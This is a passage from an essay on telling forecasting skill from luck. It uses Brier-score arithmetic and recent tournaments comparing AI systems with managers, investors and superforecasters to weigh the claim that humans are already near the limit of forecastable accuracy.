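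Such a planner can get more from its skill by choosing a plan that depends less on luck, even one with a somewhat lower average, or one that it can correct along the way. It can also divide the attempt. Splitting one bet into 400 independent bets, each 1/400 the size, leaves its expected gain the same but raises its chance of coming out ahead from 52% to 84%. A general fighting one battle can't do this, and neither can a government that has to choose a single policy.

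### Telling a brilliant move from luck

With the same numbers, an observer can learn little from one success. Suppose an observer sees a strange move and thinks there is a 10% chance that it carries the advantage of 0.05 and a 90% chance that it carries none. If the move wins, the observer should raise the 10% only to about 10.4%, because a useless move would have won nearly as often.

Skill is harder to tell from luck if the observer hears only about the winners. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a start-up founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. No way of arranging fair bets gives more than a 35 in 2,000,000 chance of doing this, or about one in 57,000. The result is therefore strong evidence of skill if the observer picked the founder in advance. But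 if several hundred thousand people tried, a few would succeed by luck, and the observer wouldn't hear about the rest.

Tournaments with questions set in advance are a better test of skill. The founder's company, Preseen, came third in the forecasting site Metaculus's spring 2026 cup, which had about fifty questions. That result makes luck a less likely explanation for the money, although one of the company's programs was only 40th partway through the summer cup.

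An observer can also avoid the noise by studying the method. In a domain with an exact simulator, the observer can replay the strange move thousands of times. Without one, they can at least ask what the player expected to happen and why, and check each expectation.

### The argument that people are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance will keep AI from greatly surpassing people in some important domains. They accept that AI can far outdo people at chess. In many other domains, they think, people are already close to the limit because most of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that it comes from randomness in the events themselves. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple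 software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

A little algebra shows what irreducible error means for a forecaster. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

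p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can remove the error that comes from chance. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% will average a Brier score (squared error, so lower is better) of 0.22, while one who correctly says 70% will average 0.21.

However, the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose an unread document would sort these 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 50% chance. A forecaster who read it would average 0.17, lower than the supposed limit of 0.21. So a mind that gathers more facts may be able to reduce error that people with fewer facts cannot.

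### A tournament with live ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested forecasts of business success with 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the forecasters used the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words to predict which projects would raise the most. The researchers registered the predictions before anyone knew the results, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Each language model judged every pair of projects twice, once in each order. The researchers divided the same comparisons among 346 managers, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera without using computers.

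| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Lowest-scoring investor | 0.04 | about 52% |

Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Gemini was the best of 19 models, so its score probably includes some luck, but several GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on Gemini alone. A GPT-5 model wrote the summaries, which may have suited other language models better than people.

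Neither the managers nor the investors were specialists in forecasting, so the tournament does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote about trained forecasters and geopolitics. But it suggests that experienced people can be far from the limit of skill in a domain that looks very noisy. Someone who saw only the managers' results might have concluded that Kickstarter success was almost random.

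### AI against the best human forecasters

Top human forecasters are much harder to beat. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

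ForecastBench also compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from the superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems.

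Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although people forecast better in teams that discuss and update their views. The objection is fair even though Good Judgment sells superforecasting, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was especially about teams. *Not So Fast* also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, so some systems may mostly be copying the market.

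*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After correction for the number of comparisons, 442 entries did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better. The test is slightly harsh because the entrants had seen a price ten days older. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

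One reason nobody stands out is that the possible edge over the market is small. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that a forecaster can beat a well-calibrated market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on 57 questions, and the margin of error on that result implies that luck shifts the score on each question by about 0.065. By the formula above, an edge of 0.03 would equal one standard error after about 5 questions, while an edge of 0.01 would need about 42. Reaching two standard errors would take four times as many questions.

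The estimate also helps in judging smaller contests. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the market on 16 races, counting the still undecided Alaska race as a Democratic win. If luck is about as large here, the difference is roughly one standard error. The races were also not independent. The superforecasters were more confident of a Democratic win than the market was in several races, so a good election for Democrats would have improved many of the superforecasters' scores at once.

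### How the argument has fared

The forecasting half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, but no comparison has clearly shown that it forecasts geopolitical questions better than they do. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, counts their forecasting and persuasion predictions among those already falsified or soon to be, but that judgment is premature for forecasting. AI has been more persuasive than human experts in text conversations, mostly because it gave people more information, but those experiments did not test whether it can get people to act against their own interests.

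AI has nevertheless caught up faster than some forecasters expected. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, recall that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen's estimate was much closer. If people are near the limit, AI's scores should now level off. In the July post, Alexander expects to have a good idea of whether this is the case within a year, and a decisive answer within two.

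Equal scores would not prove that people and programs have reached the limit, because both may be reading the same public information and missing the same facts. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks that AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that a program can do in half an hour what would take him a week, and that Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Such research could lower error that had looked irreducible. Any human forecaster would recognise the strategy, since they could use it themselves with enough time and a translator.

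Forecasters have done worse on AI itself. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alpöge released his proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Mathematics has exact rules and no element of chance, so randomness in the subject can't explain the miss. The forecasters probably misjudged how many good arguments no one had found yet.

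### Unpredictable events and undiscovered strategies

A domain can be hard to forecast and still have better strategies. In a fair lottery, nobody can predict the winning numbers, and no choice of numbers makes a ticket more likely to win. The only better strategy for a stronger mind to discover is choosing numbers that fewer people pick, so as to share the prize less often.

The dice in backgammon are just as random, but players choose how to use each roll. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained a program called TD-Gammon by self-play. For some opening rolls, it rejected the moves that experts had preferred for decades. Experts checked its choices by playing out the positions thousands of times to average out the dice. The program's moves did better, and tournament players then adopted them. Experts could have found these moves earlier, since doing so did not require predicting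 the dice.

Someone looking for strategies needs to forecast what would happen if they acted differently. AI's success on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which they can't do with an election.

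People can also be wrong about what counts as chance. Roulette is partly predictable once the ball is moving, because the ball circles the rim quite regularly before it drops and starts to bounce. Casinos have traditionally accepted bets for a few seconds during this regular motion. In 1961 the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a pocket-sized computer that timed the ball and the wheel and predicted roughly where the ball would land. They estimated its advantage at 44%. A casino can remove that advantage by closing the betting before the croupier releases the ball.
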